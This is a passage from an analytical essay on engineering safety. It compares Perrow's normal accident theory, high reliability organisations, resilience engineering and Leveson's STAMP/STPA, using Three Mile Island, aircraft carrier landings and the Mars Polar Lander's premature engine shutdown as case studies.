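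The other two problems would have remained. The feedwater valves were sound, but people had closed them. The light correctly showed that the signal had gone out, which was all it was designed to show. *Accidents, Normal* describes the crew's indications as "correct, but misleading", which also fits the pressurizer gauge. It accurately measured the level in the pressurizer, but the crew used it to judge the level elsewhere.

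The crew's training and the stalled memo would also have remained. In the next small loss of coolant, the crew would have worked in the same control room under the same rule about going solid. Better valves and pipes would make such a loss less likely, but a person can also leave a valve open. Staff at the plant had once found a valve open even though somebody checked it at the start of every shift.

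A normal accident requires failures that interact, and equipment is only one of the six places where Perrow says failure can start. Pairing these places, and allowing both failures to start in the same one, gives 21 combinations. Six involve equipment, so perfect equipment would leave 15. This count doesn't show how often each combination occurs, and if most real accidents include a broken part, perfect parts would prevent most of them. Normal accidents would still be possible unless the design, procedures and operators were perfect too, and counting all of those as "components" would make the word mean the whole plant.

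*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) disputes Perrow's definition of an accident as a failure that damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's output. It argues that accidents can happen without any failure, and cites the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed with every component working. Much of this dispute is about words, since Perrow counts a faulty design as a failure, and the lander's design was faulty. The difference matters more for prevention, because someone who thinks of accidents as failures will look for parts to strengthen or duplicate.

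### Why backups do not settle the matter

The standard way to compensate for imperfect parts is to install more of them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a computer could be more reliable than its vacuum tubes if several identical machines did the same work and the majority decided the result. If failures are independent, two channels of a safety system that each fail with probability 0.0001 over some period both fail with probability 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. No laboratory could demonstrate such a low probability by testing, and regulators depend on calculations like this to approve aircraft.

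Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels at once. If p is the probability that a channel fails, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.0001 and an illustrative β of 5%, shared causes contribute 0.000005 to the probability that both channels fail, and coincidences contribute 0.000000009. Both channels now fail about once in 200,000 periods, 500 times as often as if they were independent. The second channel makes the system 20 times safer, whereas an independent one would make it 10,000 times safer. A third would add almost nothing if the shared causes disabled it too. Analysts who assess nuclear plants estimate such fractions from operating records. When a plant has little data of its own, they start from generic values, which *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha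 Factors*, from Idaho National Laboratory, updates.

Perfect channels would remove this system's coincidences, which make up less than 0.2% of the total. They would also remove any shared causes that lay within the parts, but many of Downer's examples lie outside them. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks, and several engines failed. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its software produced a number too large for the guidance computer to handle, and both the computer and its identical backup shut down.

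Engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure by making the channels different, for example by having separate teams write the software or by measuring altitude with both pressure and radar. Downer reports that experiments have found different channels safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if their failures were independent. People from the same profession tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and different instruments on one aircraft are exposed to the same weather.

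Backups also make a system more complicated, which was Perrow's main objection to them. A mechanism has to detect that one channel has failed and switch to the other, and giving that mechanism a backup means adding another mechanism to manage it. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve and its light were both safety features, and the staff didn't use one of the backup cooling systems because they thought it might leak radioactive material.

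More parts also mean more chances of a violent failure. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and the chance that both engines stop without exploding is 0.09² = 0.0081, for a total risk of 2.8%. With four engines, total loss of power almost never happens, but the chance of an explosion rises to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.0394, so the total risk is about 3.9%. Real engines are far more reliable than these, but Boeing has used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with four.

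The political scientist Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that hiring more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. The designer Don Norman sets out Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). One is that backups can fail from a shared cause. The other two concern how people respond to backups. People shirk, checking less carefully when they know that others will check as well. Norman's own example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 reviewers had apparently missed switches installed upside down. People also overcompensate, taking more risks because they trust the backup. Leveson and colleagues find this in the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers expected a second rubber seal to hold if cold weather made the first one fail, but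 the first seal's failure led the second to fail too.

Norman adds that conscientious workers bypass precautions that get in the way of their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door. The evidence for Sagan's mechanisms is mostly cases like these. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation built from the hypotheses can show only that they are coherent, not how strong the effects are at a real site.

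Engineers still have reason to keep backups. In the calculation above, the second channel cut failures by a factor of 20. Leveson and colleagues reasonably argue that duplication protects against random failures of individual parts, particularly in loosely coupled systems, but not against a design mistake that all the duplicates share.

### Who should decide in an emergency

Perrow thought that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because trouble spreads quickly, the response has to follow a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole. Staff must carry out the rules immediately. But an interactively complex system needs operators who are free to depart from the rules, because small failures combine in unfamiliar ways and only those close to the equipment can work out what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow doubted that any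 organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and found that managers of risky systems usually centralised too much.

At Three Mile Island, the crew responded to the rising pressurizer level within minutes, following the rule their instructors had taught them, but the rule was wrong for that accident. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the core to someone who arrived about two hours in and could make more sense of the pattern because they came to it fresh. Yet other accidents might have gone worse if every crew had felt free to reason through a loss of coolant from first principles.

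Leveson and colleagues think that designers can sometimes avoid the dilemma. If anyone can put a system into a safe state without causing trouble elsewhere, junior staff can have the authority to do so without understanding the whole system. Where there is no such state, local judgement can create a new hazard. A pilot who sees danger on the runway is right to abandon the landing and climb away, but at busy airports this has brought aircraft close to others taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots can't solve that problem from the cockpit, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways. The crew at Three Mile Island had no obviously safe choice, because they believed that too much water would damage the system and too little would uncover the core. A gauge for the water in the reactor vessel would have helped them more than a different chain of command.

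### Accident rates and the chart

If Perrow's chart is right, industries in its complex and tightly coupled corner should have more accidents than the others. Leveson and colleagues argue that they don't. Nuclear weapons are in that corner, but none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Airliners are there too, and their accident rate is remarkably low. Mining and many kinds of manufacturing have high accident rates, though Perrow placed them much lower on the chart.

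This objection is weaker than it looks. Leveson and colleagues' examples of dangerous manufacturing are oil refineries and chemical plants, and Perrow himself classed chemical plants among the dangerous systems. His claim that accidents would be concentrated in those systems also covered only system accidents, his other name for normal accidents. He attributed most accidents in mining and manufacturing to ordinary component failures, which he regarded as preventable. A fair test would compare only the rates of system accidents, which someone would have to identify without knowing which industry each accident came from.

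A more serious problem is that Perrow may have arranged the chart to fit the accidents. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote in full, he acknowledged that he had perhaps inferred each industry's coupling and interactions "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" in it, and then looked for features to match. He saw no way to avoid this circularity except to test the scheme on systems he hadn't examined. Until someone does, the chart illustrates the theory but can't count as evidence for it.

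Leveson and colleagues would rather classify designs than industries. Spacecraft designers, for instance, use conservative, loosely coupled designs, although Perrow listed space missions as tightly coupled. They suspect that he generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design was standard for political reasons. They also point out that the chart covers only the likelihood of an accident, not how much harm it would do. A bakery may have complex interactions, for example, but an accident there could not devastate a town.

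Perrow himself conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that system accidents are rare and that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent. He also conceded that the best-known disasters since his 1984 book, among them the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of Challenger, were not system accidents. Designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, and the disasters were clearly avoidable. He offered other explanations for them, namely that owners press for more output, investigators have an interest in blaming operators, and the public bears much of the cost.

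He also used Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, to explain why catastrophes are rare. A release of toxic gas kills thousands only if the volume is large, the wind blows the wrong way, and many people live nearby without warning or protection. He cites a US government count of 17 releases at American plants in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the other conditions were absent each time. This explanation is persuasive, but it applies to accidents of every kind and doesn't depend on complexity or coupling.

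Perrow remarked that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at the site without visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same criticism applies to his own method, because someone who studies disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems will find complexity and tight coupling every time.

### Abandon, shrink or redesign

Perrow concluded from the theory that if an accident in a system is inevitable, and the system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He held the same view 30 years later. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, he wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

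An accident that is "inevitable" in the long run may still be unlikely within a lifetime. If an accident has probability r in each year that one plant operates, the chance of at least one accident in N plant-years is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows, however small r may be. For 400 plants that run for 50 years, or 20,000 plant-years, that chance is about 86% if r is one in 10,000, but about 2% if r is one in a million. To decide whether to keep a technology, people need to know the accident rate, the harm an accident would cause, and the dangers of whatever would replace the technology, and the theory provides none of these.

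In 1981 Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and predicted about 16 more in the next five years. The prediction is hard to check because it includes near accidents. But the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though Perrow's theory would have led many readers to expect something worse in the more than four decades since. The NRC also lists changes made since the accident to plant design, operator training, instruments and the sharing of information between plants, and several of them deal directly with what went wrong in 1979.

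Leveson and colleagues dispute the claim that complexity makes accidents inevitable. Perrow assumes that safety measures add complexity, and they agree that backups do. But they consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or add an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous combination of actions. They can also shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong two. These measures make the system simpler, or at least no harder to understand.

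Redesign was one of Perrow's own recommendations, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. He allowed that engineers might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable, but he doubted that owners would pay for it. Canada's reactors, he wrote, were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The United States had enlarged a small reactor designed for the navy to what he considered an unsafe size, in order to make electricity more cheaply. Leveson and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers don't make every system linear and loosely coupled, since such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job at an acceptable cost.

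## The case for well-run organisations and skilled operators

Societies have kept most of the systems that Perrow wanted to abandon or rebuild, so people have to run them as they are. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do this well. They called them high reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their examples were air traffic control, the electricity grid of a Californian utility, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They credited the good records mainly to the way people worked together. Some of the equipment was crude. On the carriers, sailors read sophisticated radar screens but logged the data in grease pencil.

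### On the flight deck

An aircraft carrier has many features that would seem to make it unreliable. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young and largely inexperienced crew. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. No two ships are quite alike. The manuals explain single tasks in detail but rarely how the tasks fit together, and the researchers doubted that anyone in the Navy was familiar with all of them.

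Landings show how the crew copes. Cables across the deck stop each aircraft, and four engines below control how hard the cables pull. Sailors must set each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook that catches the cable, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck. Teams in separate compartments set the engines, people in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen more may be listening. Experienced listeners hardly follow the talk, but they react almost at once to anything that departs from the usual pattern.

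By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the USS Enterprise. The landings took about a million settings, and nobody had recorded a wrong one that caused the loss of an aircraft. The low error rate across the whole fleet is better evidence of reliability than this one ship's clean record. Senior staff recalled six or seven serious errors in the fleet in 20 years, from which Rochlin and his co-authors estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, an average ship would get through a million settings without a serious error about 37% of the time.

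Neither figure measures how much the listeners contribute. That would require a count of the wrong settings they caught, but the Navy kept no record of errors that the crew corrected in time.

Rochlin and colleagues also thought that the constant turnover helped, because it forces everyone to keep teaching and learning. New officers question old routines, and long-serving petty officers defend them. In a stable workplace, they argued, people relax and stop checking. On one carrier they followed, the Navy had cut preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money. The ship had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. This is the closest the study comes to a comparison, though it rests on the observers' impressions.

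### Central rules and local decisions

Aircraft carriers seem to manage being centralised and decentralised at once, which Perrow doubted an organisation could do. Their formal hierarchy is steep, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who was wrong to do so, and officers often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and appeal to a higher rank only when they can't agree. One senior officer thought of these arrangements as "overlays" on the formal structure, each in force at different times.

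Other organisations of this kind also pass decisions down to the lowest level that can carry them out, according to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. It gives the example of an emergency team that completely reorganises itself after finding hazardous materials at what looked like a garage fire.

The psychologist Karl Weick explained how people on the spot can act alone without causing chaos. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his view that the organisation trains its members until they respond to a crisis in the same way, and also keeps a clear chain of command. Most of the central control therefore happens beforehand, in training, and colleagues can predict what someone acting alone will do.

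This is a good answer to Perrow for emergencies that the trainers foresaw. The crew at Three Mile Island had also learned a uniform response, and it was the wrong one. Staff must therefore be able to notice when their training doesn't fit the facts. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld listed five habits that they thought made this more likely:

- preoccupation with failure: staff report small anomalies promptly and treat them as symptoms of a wider problem;
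- reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first convenient explanation and seek out people who see the matter differently;
- sensitivity to operations: they watch what the system is doing now, including whether its safeguards still work;
- commitment to resilience: they expect errors, and practise containing them and recovering;
- deference to expertise: in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

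The crew at Three Mile Island blamed a hot pipe on an old leak and a pressure spike on a faulty instrument. A crew more reluctant to simplify might have looked for one cause behind both. But that is easy to say in hindsight, and the habits attributed to well-run organisations are so broad that an investigator could probably find a lapse in at least one of them before any accident. They are therefore more useful as advice to managers than as a theory that can be tested against cases.

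### Systems that always run with faults

Researchers in a related school, resilience engineering, start from ordinary work rather than from exceptional organisations. Its leading figures include Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with machines. The physician Richard Cook set out much of the school's thinking in 18 short points in *How Complex Systems Fail*.

Like Perrow, Cook thinks a catastrophe requires several small faults in combination, because backups, procedures and trained people stop nearly all single faults. People therefore tolerate faults that are harmless on their own, and any large system always contains many of them, in a changing mix. This is why complex systems "run as broken systems". They keep working because they have backups and because staff adapt, for example by moving resources to where they expect trouble, cutting production or keeping a way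 to retreat. In Cook's view, people create safety from moment to moment, and it does not reside in any one person, device or department.

Perrow concentrated on the rare day when a combination gets through, and Cook on the many days when somebody stops it.

The adjustments often depart from the written rules. Dulac and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, even in nuclear power plants, and that the changes look reasonable given the workload and time available. Cook adds that every such action is a gamble. After an accident, people see only that the gamble failed and forget that the successes were gambles too.

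Hollnagel proposed studying how work succeeds. Leveson's *Safety-III* reproduces Hollnagel's table comparing two approaches, which he calls Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for failures, and managers regard people mainly as a hazard. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. Investigators first find out how the work usually succeeds, and managers regard people as a resource because they can adapt. Hollnagel's reason for studying success is that things "basically happen in the same way" whether they end well or badly.

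Suppose nurses skip a certain check on 30% of shifts, and investigators find a skipped check before 30% of accidents. Nurses skip the check no more often before accidents than at other times, so these figures don't suggest that skipping it causes accidents. But investigators who study only accidents will see only the second figure, and will probably recommend a stricter rule. They can discover their mistake only by visiting shifts without accidents. Perrow complained that investigators rarely make such visits, and Hollnagel's proposal would supply the comparison they lack.

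### What a correct machine leaves to people

If these schools are right, perfect machines would remove only some of the faults that operators deal with. A machine that always meets its specification still leaves operators to handle the situations that the specification omitted, as the reactor computer did when it froze the controls and sounded its alarm. Operators can make up for such gaps only if they have accurate information, permission to depart from the procedure, and enough time, which the reactor's operators did not have.

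Writing a more complete specification is harder than it may seem. The Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on the carrier USS Carl Vinson. Rochlin and colleagues report that ZOG could not work as originally intended without almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. This knowledge was nearly impossible to collect without a special effort, because much of it was not written down and no one person had all of it. Proving ZOG's software correct would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

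Better machines may also change how well people handle situations that a plant's specification doesn't cover. Suppose a plant has 1,000 such situations a year, and its operators handle 999 of them safely. If the operators become slightly less skilled and handle only 995 safely, accidents from these situations rise from one a year to five. A perfect machine would then have to prevent more than four other accidents a year to make the plant safer overall.

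Cook argues that operators learn where the limits of safe operation lie by encountering failure, so a system that rarely fails gives them little chance to learn. He also argues that new technology that removes frequent, minor failures often makes rare, serious ones possible, and these are hard to foresee. Both claims are plausible, but he offers no cases or figures to support them.

### Slack by design

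The high reliability researchers presented the organisations they studied as complex, tightly coupled systems that still avoided accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that the systems were loosely coupled, because engineers had designed them that way. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues noticed this themselves, and in a note they contrast carriers with civil air traffic control, where controllers keep a wide safety margin by following fixed rules such as five-mile spacing. Even on a carrier, officers can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere in peacetime.

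If so, these organisations don't refute Perrow, because they followed his advice to loosen the coupling and it worked. Their staff still matter, since five miles of spacing between aircraft provides slack only while controllers maintain it. But the same habits might achieve much less in a system without slack.

The two sides also interpret the same facts differently. Leveson and colleagues call the carrier's environment stable, with only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, such as jets and the angled deck. Rochlin and colleagues describe the same changes as upheavals that forced crews to relearn their jobs at sea. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and colleagues infer that the systems can't have been interactively complex, because Perrow used that term only for systems whose interactions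 nobody can fully predict. Yet Rochlin and colleagues thought that no one, on or off the ship, could know every task and its order. The accounts are compatible if each person understood their own equipment and the crew as a whole knew the rest. Dividing knowledge this way can still leave dangerous gaps, as happened when the warning from Davis-Besse didn't reach other plants.

Letting operators act on their own authority is useful in fewer situations than the flight deck example suggests. A sailor there can make only one kind of decision alone, to stop, and stopping is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, where different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision might have seemed sensible to the person who made it,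 but none of them knew how the decisions would combine, and more freedom to act alone would not have shown them.

Carriers in peacetime also face little pressure to put other goals before safety. If the weather is bad, officers can postpone the exercise. At NASA, by contrast, managers gave space shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. An organisation under that kind of pressure can't wait until it knows almost everything about its technology.

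Dulac and colleagues suspect that carriers perform worse in war, though they found no statistics. They point to the missile cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, and to the Enterprise, which ran aground. The Enterprise is a poor example of combat stress, because Rochlin and colleagues place the grounding off San Diego and connect it with a demanding exercise that combined two usually held separately. The grounding still suggests that an organisation with excellent habits can suffer when its superiors ask too much of it.

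### Reliability under another name

The phrase "high reliability" also worries engineers. Dulac and colleagues describe an operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident as "unreliable but safe". The crew at Three Mile Island was reliable when it cut the flow of water, because it followed its training. High reliability researchers admire people who know when to break a rule, but a manager who takes the name literally may reward those who never do.

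Letting operators depart from procedures is also risky. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and have frequently caused them, and that the information needed to tell the cases apart is usually available only in hindsight. Cook uses the same point about hindsight to defend operators from blame. The defence is fair, but the point also means that nobody can count on operators to choose correctly.

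Leveson objects to Hollnagel's vocabulary on similar grounds. She argues that increasing what goes right doesn't necessarily reduce what goes wrong. In her example, a chemical plant reliably makes its product while leaking toxic material. She also denies that Safety-I was ever the prevailing approach. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection, and engineers have spent at least a century trying to prevent accidents instead of waiting for them. She warns against learning from success alone, because a procedure that has always worked has been tested only in the conditions people have met so far, and because success makes people overconfident.

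Leveson's criticism of the definitions is convincing. A safety engineer has to know which losses to prevent, and "things go right" doesn't identify them. But Hollnagel's point about comparison still holds. Investigators need to know what people do on uneventful days, and they can look for hazards on the same visit. Leveson herself writes that engineers leave people in systems they could automate because people have advantages over machines. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should anticipate trouble. Leveson assigns that work to safety specialists who use systematic methods and consult the staff, and she thinks it unfair to hold nurses or technicians responsible for it.

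She makes a more damaging claim about high reliability theory. She writes that organisations that followed its principles "religiously" were involved in some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the investigations of the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A defender could answer that the companies had adopted the theory's language without its habits, and that may be true. But if every accident is taken as proof that an organisation wasn't really a high reliability one, no accident can count against the theory.

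### What a long record without accidents can prove

Roberts proposed that an organisation belongs in this group if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that, for many hazardous activities, one can imagine a catastrophe at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant could pass the test within a day. They would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They say carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, although they give no figure. This needn't contradict the one-in-a-million estimate, which covered wrong settings of the arresting gear but not mistakes by pilots.

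Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) put high reliability theory to a harder test by examining the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had every reason to make their safety a priority, and it had discipline, training and backups. But Sagan found alarming near misses, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Leveson and colleagues admire his collection of near misses but think it fits both theories. The cases could show how lucky the country was or how well its defences held.

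The absence of an accidental detonation also settles little. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of one at 1% a year and an optimist puts it at 0.01%. The probability of 60 years without a detonation is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, on the pessimist's estimate and 0.9999⁶⁰, or about 99%, on the optimist's. Sixty years without one therefore favour the optimist by less than two to one, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. The record is strong evidence against an estimate of 10% a year, which would give such a run a probability of less than 1 in 500.

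We can learn more from near misses if historians establish what stopped each one, because a count alone doesn't show whether safety practices or luck prevented an accident. If trained people or deliberate checks stopped nearly all of them, that supports the high reliability researchers, whereas Perrow's view gains support if many ended harmlessly because of the weather or because a second fault happened not to occur.

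Choosing organisations for their good records can also mistake luck for skill. Imagine 100 organisations, each with a 1% chance of disaster every year whatever its habits. After 50 years, about 60 of them would have had no disaster. Researchers who visited only those 60 would find some practices in common, but none of the practices would explain the record. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies also covered only units within larger organisations, and these units did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations, for instance, are one part of an aircraft carrier's work, which also includes navigation, handling weapons and feeding 6,000 people.

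The same book tells of an officer who inspected a gun drill and asked what one of the men was doing. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man's job was to hold the horses, which were no longer there. High reliability organisations probably preserve some obsolete drills too. Rochlin and colleagues found it hard to tell which old routines on the carriers kept people safe and which were only traditions.

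## The case for designing safety into the whole system

A sailor who inherits a routine without the reason for it can't tell whether the routine is safe to drop. Leveson wants engineers to write such reasons down before they build anything, starting from the losses and hazards of the whole system. She agrees with Perrow that reliable parts no longer prevent accidents in complex systems, but thinks engineers can look for dangerous interactions in advance and design against them.

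### Safety as a control problem

Accident reports usually describe a chain of events. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects that investigators have to choose where the chain begins, and often stop at a cause that is familiar or politically acceptable. One of her examples is the 1994 friendly-fire shootdown of a helicopter over the no-fly zone in Iraq. One link in the official chain was that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the zone's radio frequency. An independent account added that the commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the switch to reduce a different danger. An investigator who stopped at the pilots might have recommended stricter discipline, which would not have changed what the pilots did, because they were following orders.

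Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes accidents to inadequate control. Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a relationship between parts that must hold to keep the system out of hazardous states. For example, the power must never be on while the access door to a high-voltage source is open. An engineer can't check this by examining the door or the power switch alone.

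Something has to enforce each constraint, usually a control loop. In the loop described in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), a controller gives commands, actuators carry them out on a process, and sensors report the state of the process back to the controller. The controller may also have a process model, a representation of the process it controls. A thermostat's process model may be one stored temperature, while a plant operator's is what the operator thinks is happening in the plant.

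Control loops also exist at higher levels. Managers control staff through procedures and budgets, regulators control companies, and governments control regulators. Each level restricts what the level below may do and needs feedback on whether those restrictions work. The warning from Davis-Besse, which never reached other plants, was feedback of this kind.

STAMP also covers accidents caused by broken parts. In the Challenger accident, Leveson writes, the rubber seals did not adequately control the release of propellant gas. But if a leaking seal counts as inadequate control, it is hard to think of an accident that wouldn't, so no accident could show that STAMP is wrong. STAMP is better understood as a way of describing accidents, and its usefulness depends on whether it helps engineers find hazards they would otherwise miss.

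### When the controller's model is wrong

A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident if its model of the process it controls is wrong. Suppose a spacecraft is landing on its engines, and its software has one rule, to stop the engines when the model shows contact with the ground.

| Actual position | Process model | Software's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the ground | No contact | Keeps the engines on | Descent continues safely |
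| On the ground | Contact | Stops the engines | Safe landing |
| On the ground | No contact | Keeps the engines on | The craft may tip over |
| Above the ground | Contact | Stops the engines | The craft falls |

The software obeys its rule in all four rows. People can make the same kind of error, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they judged how much water was around the core by the level in the pressurizer.

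A process model may be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a sensor sends nothing, reports late or picks up noise. It can also go out of date if the controller stores a reading and keeps acting on it after the situation has changed.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Contact with the Mars Polar Lander ended as planned shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, but NASA never heard from it again. The lander transmitted nothing during its descent, so any account of the crash is an inference. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, nevertheless finds "little doubt" that the engines shut down too early.

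Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and counted two contact readings in a row as a touchdown. It could not stop the engines until the radar had detected an altitude of 40 metres. After that, a touchdown on any one leg was enough to stop them, because the lander might overturn if the engines ran for more than 50 milliseconds after contact.

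The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the craft was still on its parachute, and the jolt tended to set off the sensors. In tests the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two in a row, and one shorter than 10 never did. In between, the result depended on timing. JPL describes what the software would have done after a long enough signal:

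| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored result | Engine shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No touchdown | Blocked |
| Legs unfold at 1,500 m | Contact, briefly | Touchdown | Blocked |
| Rest of the descent to 40 m | No contact | Touchdown | Blocked |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact, so the sensor passes its check | Touchdown | Allowed |
| Immediately afterwards | No contact | Touchdown | Engines stop |

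The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second, or 50 miles an hour.

Leveson's claim that the legs and the software both met their requirements is true of the written specifications. JPL cites no requirement that the legs violated, and the brief signals were part of their normal behaviour. The software took 100 readings a second, checked for faulty sensors once shutdown became possible, and registered a landing event after two consecutive contact readings from any good sensor, all as specified. The specification did not require the two readings to come after the check.

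As a safeguard, however, the requirements for the whole spacecraft said that the software should not begin using the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. Whoever transferred the requirements to the software specification left that sentence out. The software therefore met its own specification, but arguably not the spacecraft's requirements. The missing sentence was also ambiguous. A programmer could read it as forbidding engine shutdown above 40 metres, which the software did prevent, or as forbidding the software to keep any result from earlier readings.

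Advocates of correct components can fairly say that a systematic comparison of the two specifications would have exposed the omission. The lander is a good example of correct parts interacting badly, but the interaction could have been specified, and somebody had nearly done so.

Feedback between the people building the lander was also poor. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals. In June 1998, a test of the unfolding legs with the software running might have revealed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

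The people who might have caught these lapses were short of time. JPL reports that the project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The review board blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. It also criticised the decision to send no data during the descent. That decision was defensible for one project trying to save money, but it deprived later missions of evidence about what went wrong.

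### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP. The lander can illustrate each of its four steps, although the right questions are much easier to ask when we already know the answer.

The analysts first identify the losses and hazards. Here the loss is the destruction of the lander. One hazard is that it approaches the ground faster than its legs can withstand. Another is that its engines keep firing after touchdown.

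They then draw the control structure. The landing software is the controller, the engines are the actuators, and the descent is the process. Feedback comes from the leg sensors and the radar. The software's process model records whether the lander has passed 40 metres, whether each leg has touched down, and whether each sensor is working.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, list four ways, which can be applied to the command to stop the engines:

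| How a command can be unsafe | The command to stop the descent engines |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The lander is on the ground and the engines keep firing, so it may tip over |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The lander is still above the ground, so it falls |
| The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or out of sequence | The command comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, so the lander may tip over |
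| A safe command ends too soon or lasts too long | A single stop command has no duration, but the engines fire in pulses, and pulses that end too soon leave the lander falling too fast |

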